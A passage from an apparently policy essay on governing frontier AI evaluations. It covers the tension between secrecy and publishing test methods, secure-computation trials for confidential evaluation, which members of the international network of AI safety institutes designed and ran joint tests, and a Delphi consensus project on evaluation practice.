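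An unpublished method is of little use in a code of practice. If a company told the AI Office that its model had passed the American review, the AI Office would not know how many attempts the testers made at each server, what tools the model had, or what score counted as a pass. The testing might have been excellent work by people with access to secret intelligence, but the AI Office could not check whether it met the requirements of Appendix 3.

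There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Publishing it could help criminals, leak test questions into training data, or show an adversary which abilities most worry US agencies, and so where to look for weaknesses. The Network's members left open how much to share. In its account of their discussion, the AI Security Institute noted that the tension between sharing and secrecy is probably smaller for harmless abilities, which do not include hacking.

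These reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the method. An agency could announce that it gives a model ten attempts to break into each server, counts the server as breached if any attempt succeeds, and acts when the model breaches half of them. None of this would reveal a security flaw. It might help a developer aim for a score just below the threshold, but the companies that officials briefed may already have that advantage. Canada's institute proposed a similar division between methods and dangerous details.

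Technical tools can protect both the evaluator's secrets and the company's. In 2024, the software organisation OpenMined worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to demonstrate a secure computation system, meant to let an evaluator run confidential questions on a company's confidential model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the demonstration used GPT-2, a small and long outdated model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret benchmark. The computation took just over a minute. This shows that the idea can work on a small scale, but not that evaluators can run a long agent task on a leading model this way.

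In a later collaboration involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the company could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to Google DeepMind researchers. The collaborators published their method but no score. This is more useful to someone writing a code than a score alone would be, because other evaluators can adopt the method or find fault with it. For its AILuminate benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons takes the simpler precaution of keeping reserve sets of prompts, so that it can replace the ones in use.

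### Who designed the joint tests, and who ran them

Even a fully public method may reflect the priorities of a few countries. Adan and colleagues examined this by coding what each of the Network's ten members did in the three joint testing exercises. This gave 29 records, one per member per exercise, because the United States did not take part in the third. For each record, they looked for evidence of who designed the tests and who ran the models.

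They distinguish two kinds of influence over evaluation design. An institute has framework authority if it decides what counts as harm, which metrics and graders to use, and how to analyse the results. It has content authority if it contributes tasks, data or languages within rules that others set. For example, a team that writes a new fraud task has content authority, but it can't decide whether an AI agent passes it.

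| Member | Documented model runs | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| The lead institutes | In every exercise they led | Built the analysis tools |
| Australia | Second and third exercises | Ran independent tests |
| France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office | Third exercise | Ran tests or variations of them |
| Canada | None | Translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, and contributed to the cyber analysis |
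| Kenya | None | Annotated and analysed Kiswahili, then also built new tasks and tools |

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. Its staff wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, making it one of only two members outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. Four members outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run models. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring system. Kenyan researchers could therefore add a local risk to the test, but the exercise did not give them what they needed to repeat the test independently.

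AI graders in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and Kenya did not control the grading tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors, but they point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools.

Canada's position shows that national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The public documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models, and a small institute might sensibly prefer to spend its time on translation and analysis. The evidence on the first exercise is especially thin because its report names only the three lead institutes, so the study has no record of what the other seven members did.

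The study recommends that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would be fairly easy for fraud tasks on a public model. But for a biological weapons test, each additional laboratory that held the full material would increase the risk of a leak, so members might have to share control over the design and analysis without sharing every dangerous file.

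Adan and colleagues use the AI Office as their example of a body that ran tests others had designed, which has direct consequences for the EU code. That experience should help the AI Office repeat a company's evaluation and spot practical mistakes. It helps less in deciding whether the company chose the right test, which is often the harder question in a dispute over the state of the art.

The researchers' idea of control over infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and access to models, also applies to the leading institutes. UK AISI, one of the Network's best-equipped members, has public funding and its own testing software, but it is only partly independent by this measure because companies control its access to unreleased models.

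### What a mixed panel could agree on

A consensus study can bring the competing authors together without putting any of them in charge. Evals-Consensus, a project to agree on evaluation practices, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. They can change their minds without backing down in front of a colleague or competitor.

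AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the project as, in effect, a preregistered protocol with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. Registering a protocol in advance makes it harder for organisers to change the rules after seeing the answers. But the newsletter also invited readers to volunteer, and those who do probably care more about careful evaluation than the average developer.

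The project published its first guidance in mid-2026, after a public consultation. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that individuals and organisations around the world had signed an accompanying statement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, discussed some of the failures that such practices could reduce, including unclear reporting and developers training models to do well on a particular test.

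Evaluators can agree on some practices more easily than others. Few would object to recording a model's version, but they might well disagree about how many attempts to make.

Outside verification would probably be harder still. An evaluator can improve its own records without giving anyone else new rights, but external checks take time, may expose confidential material, and let someone else decide that the evaluator's work isn't good enough. Participants could therefore agree on what good work looks like but disagree about who should check it.

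A list of practices that everyone accepted can also hide differences of interest between public bodies. UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill and the AI Office does not, so the two might want different amounts of outside checking.

The answers from providers' employees would be the most useful result for the AI Office. If these employees accepted a practice, the AI Office could cite their agreement as evidence that it meets the Code's definition of best practice, although individual employees don't necessarily speak for their companies. Even if they rejected external verification, the AI Office could argue that the state of the art requires it, or use its own legal powers to inspect the evaluation.
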